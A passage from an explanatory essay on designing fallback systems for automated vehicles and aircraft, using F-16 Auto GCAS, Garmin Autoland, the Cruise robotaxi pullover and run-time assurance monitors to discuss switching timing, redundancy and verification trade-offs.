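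A fallback should first do no harm, as a problem with Cirrus jets shows. Cirrus credits its whole-aircraft parachutes with saving 270 lives. But in 2023 the FAA issued a directive for the company's SF50 jets because the autopilot mode linked to the parachute had activated in flight without a command, in one accident and one less serious incident. The remedy included disabling that mode.

Auto GCAS also needs very little diagnosis, because the same pull-up is right whether the pilot has fainted or is looking at the wrong instrument. Cruise's pullover, by contrast, depended on the software correctly identifying where the car had hit someone. The late trigger also helps, since in the last second or two before impact almost any climb is better than continuing. In exchange, the system gives up some protection whenever its data are doubtful and has no time for a second attempt.

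In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If these were independent and representative, they would rule out a failure rate above about 0.18 percent. But each flight averaged 16 pull-ups with the same aircraft and crew, so the evidence is weaker than 1,670 independent pull-ups would provide.

The service record is more persuasive. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. The Air Force had expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service. However, these counts leave out any cases in which the system failed.

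The FAA VAIL Project fills part of that gap by reporting that F-16s had no accidents of this type in more than eight years after the system entered service. At the earlier rate of about 2.6 a year, the Air Force would have expected 21. Even if aircraft with the system did only half the flying, about ten accidents would have been likely, and the chance of having none by luck would be less than 1 in 10,000. Better training may explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

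The US Navy plans to install the ground collision avoidance system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, Aviation Week reported in 2026. Israel is about to fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

### Switching while the backup can still succeed

Auto GCAS is an example of *run-time assurance*, which works like Sha's Simplex architecture. A monitor switches from a complex controller to a simple backup while the backup can still prevent the accident. The complex controller may be a neural network or, as in the F-16, a person. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the timing of the switch, but not the complex controller.

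For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the latest safe distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with a delay of half a second, the car covers 10 metres before it starts to slow down. On a dry road, braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 33 metres, so the monitor must switch at least 43 metres from the obstacle. The last column shows what happens if it always switches at 43 metres.

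| Road | Deceleration | Latest safe switch | Speed at the obstacle after a switch at 43 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 43 metres | 0 |
| Wet | 3 m/s² | 77 metres | 51 km/h |
| Icy | 1 m/s² | 210 metres | 66 km/h |

A mathematical proof that the car always stops in time would hold only for the dry road. On the wet road, the car would hit the obstacle at 51 km/h even if the monitor, the backup and the brakes all worked as designed.

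It makes more sense to limit the car's speed than to have the monitor always assume ice. A monitor that assumed ice would take over whenever something stood within 210 metres, which in a city is most of the time. On a wet road, a car travelling at 53 km/h can stop within 43 metres, so the designer can keep the same switching distance and require the main controller to slow down in the rain. The car then needs a reliable way to tell that the road is wet, and should assume it is when in doubt.

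Engineers have to measure both sides of this compromise. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (2025) evaluated a NASA system tuned for small civilian aircraft on "protection" (the crashes it prevents) and "nuisance" (the pilots it interrupts unnecessarily). The protection figure alone is not very informative, because a monitor that takes over constantly would score very well on it.

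The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. If it hands control back as soon as the obstacle is 44 metres away, the car may alternate between its two controllers, as one of the drones tested by Chambers and colleagues did before it nearly crashed. Requiring a wider margin or a complete stop before switching back prevents this. Auto GCAS returns control only once the aircraft is on a safe path, whereas the A330's computers on Qantas 72 resumed normal operation after a fixed time.

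### Using the fallback every day

Jacob Gabrielson, the Amazon engineer who advises against fallbacks, says teams that can't avoid one should run it constantly in ordinary service, so that it becomes as dependable as the main system. A periodic proof test checks whether the parts still work, while daily use also exposes the routine to situations that nobody planned.

Robotaxis could run their emergency pullover software routinely by using it to pull over at the end of every trip. A fleet of 1,000 cars making 20 trips a day each would then run it 20,000 times a day. If the software were used only in emergencies, and each car drove 50,000 miles a year with one emergency per 100,000 miles, the fleet would run it only 500 times a year.

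But all those ordinary pullovers start with working sensors and nobody under the car, so they test the action without testing the trigger or the diagnosis, which is where Cruise's routine went wrong. Auto GCAS gets roughly the opposite kind of testing. Its monitor runs on every flight, so pilots soon notice if it tends to interrupt them, but it rarely performs the pull-up.

A fallback that is used every day must also be good enough for normal operations. Airliners routinely land automatically in very low visibility, but the standards require two or three copies of important equipment and suitable installations at the airport. Garmin considered this too expensive for small aircraft, so Autoland is not allowed to run on normal flights and has hardly been used in service. Reliable Robotics, an American company, is taking the more expensive approach with an autopilot for the Cessna Caravan that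 is meant to handle every phase of normal flight, including landing.

### Stepping down gradually

The King Air's pilots had to accept everything Autoland did or switch it off. A design with intermediate steps could have let them use the radio freely while the system kept flying. Cars can likewise slow down or avoid difficult roads before they have to stop, so a mistaken diagnosis is less likely to do harm.

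Each extra mode adds transitions to check. If a system can switch from any mode to any other, two modes have two transitions and five have 20. The problem with the A330's memory routine and the drones' takeoff fault both occurred around such a transition.

People can also lose track of which mode a system is in. An Air Inter A320 crashed in 1992, killing 87 people, probably because the pilots had entered a command in the wrong autopilot mode, according to The Air Current. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told the publication that automating a function completely is generally safer because it removes errors in how people and machines interact. A step that ends by suddenly handing control to a person also carries the risks seen in the Air France 447 crash.

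Dietrich's point is a good reason not to share the steering between pilots and Autoland, but a weak reason to lock the radio, because changing frequency doesn't alter the flight path. Designers can reasonably keep control of the vehicle's motion all-or-nothing and still let people take back everything else.

### Rechecking during the maneuver

A fallback that checks the situation only once relies on a diagnosis that may be wrong or soon out of date. Autoland rechecks some conditions and can change its destination if the weather worsens. But it doesn't detect people or vehicles on the runway, read notices about closed runways or avoid other aircraft. It also can't abandon a landing and climb away for another attempt (a go-around).

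Rechecking helps only if the system can do something safe with the result. A car that detects unexpected resistance while pulling over can stop. At 7.7 mph, the Cruise robotaxi's top speed during the dragging, a car that took half a second to react and then braked at 4 metres per second squared would stop within about 3.2 metres. An aircraft seconds from touchdown has to climb, avoid terrain and make a second approach, so a go-around is another fallback that needs its own verification.

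Repeated checks also cause false alarms. If each check has a 1 percent chance of wrongly stopping the maneuver and the car makes 20 of them, about 18 percent of the maneuvers will end early, some of them in a traffic lane. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce this to about 0.2 percent if the errors were independent. But a dirty sensor can give the same false alarm every time, and waiting for a second alarm delays the response when the first one is real.

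### Giving the backup its own resources

A backup with its own sensors, computer and power supply is less likely to fail at the same time as the main system. If each system fails on one demand in 1,000, and the failures are unrelated, both fail on one demand in a million. If just 5 percent of the main system's failures also disable the backup, both fail on about one demand in 20,000, roughly 50 times as often. Removing a shared cable or power supply then does more good than making either system more reliable.

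Autoland depends heavily on GPS. If the signal disappears, the aircraft flies straight ahead and doesn't try to land until the signal returns. This is sensible in a brief gap, but in a long outage the aircraft would run out of fuel. A second way to navigate would remove this weakness but make the system more expensive, heavier and harder to maintain.

Separate hardware doesn't help if both systems share a wrong assumption, as the two guidance units on Ariane 5 did. A backup that measures something else gives more protection. After a collision, for example, a pressure sensor under the car and a camera beside it are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. Remote staff are also a shared resource, since a whole fleet can overload them at once.

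### Fixed routines or plans made on the spot?

A single fixed maneuver suits the F-16 because its powerful engine lets it climb out of almost any danger. Transport and light aircraft climb less well, so the FAA VAIL Project's designs for them choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. The monitor has to predict three paths instead of one, which takes more computing but hardly complicates the logic. Engineers can still test each maneuver separately.

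Planning a new maneuver during the emergency would fit the situation best, because the planner could account for the truck behind, a gap on the shoulder and the wet road, but such a planner would be far harder to verify. If the safety of a braking routine depends on four quantities, such as speed and road grip, and engineers try ten values of each, they have 10,000 combinations to check. A planner that also responds to the position and velocity of five nearby vehicles has 20 more quantities, four for each vehicle, which makes 10<sup>24</sup> combinations. Checking them all at a million per second would take about 30 billion years, so engineers can only sample them or search them cleverly.

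A learned fallback also has few real emergencies to learn from, so its developers have to train it mostly on simulated ones. These include only the dangers the developers thought of and represented realistically. If nobody simulates a person under the car, a learned fallback can't be expected to stay still any more than a fixed one can.

One compromise is to have a planner propose maneuvers and a simple checker accept or reject them. If the checker rejects them all, the vehicle takes a fixed action. As in Sha's sorting example, checking a result can be much easier than producing it. Before the Cruise robotaxi hit the pedestrian, its software had detected that the space directly ahead was occupied. A checker that rejected any path through occupied space might have blocked the pullover, even though the collision software got the location of the impact wrong. But checking a path through traffic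 is less certain than checking a sorted list, because the path's safety depends on what other people do next.

The choice of design should depend on how much the right action varies and how much time there is. If one action is better than doing nothing in almost every case that can trigger it, as with the F-16's pull-up, a planner adds complexity for little gain. After a robotaxi collision, the right action varies widely, but the car can usually stay put while it checks, so a short list of verified actions seems better. Autoland has many minutes, which it uses to choose a runway before flying a largely standard approach.

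Helicopters will make that division harder. AIN reports that Skyryse, an American company, announced an emergency landing system for both airplanes and helicopters in March 2026. A modified helicopter using its software had demonstrated automatic touchdowns in 2025 by *autorotation*, in which the rotor keeps turning without engine power as the aircraft descends. A helicopter descending this way may have no runway within reach, so the software would have to make its most difficult choice, where to land, with very little time to find and check a clear patch of ground.
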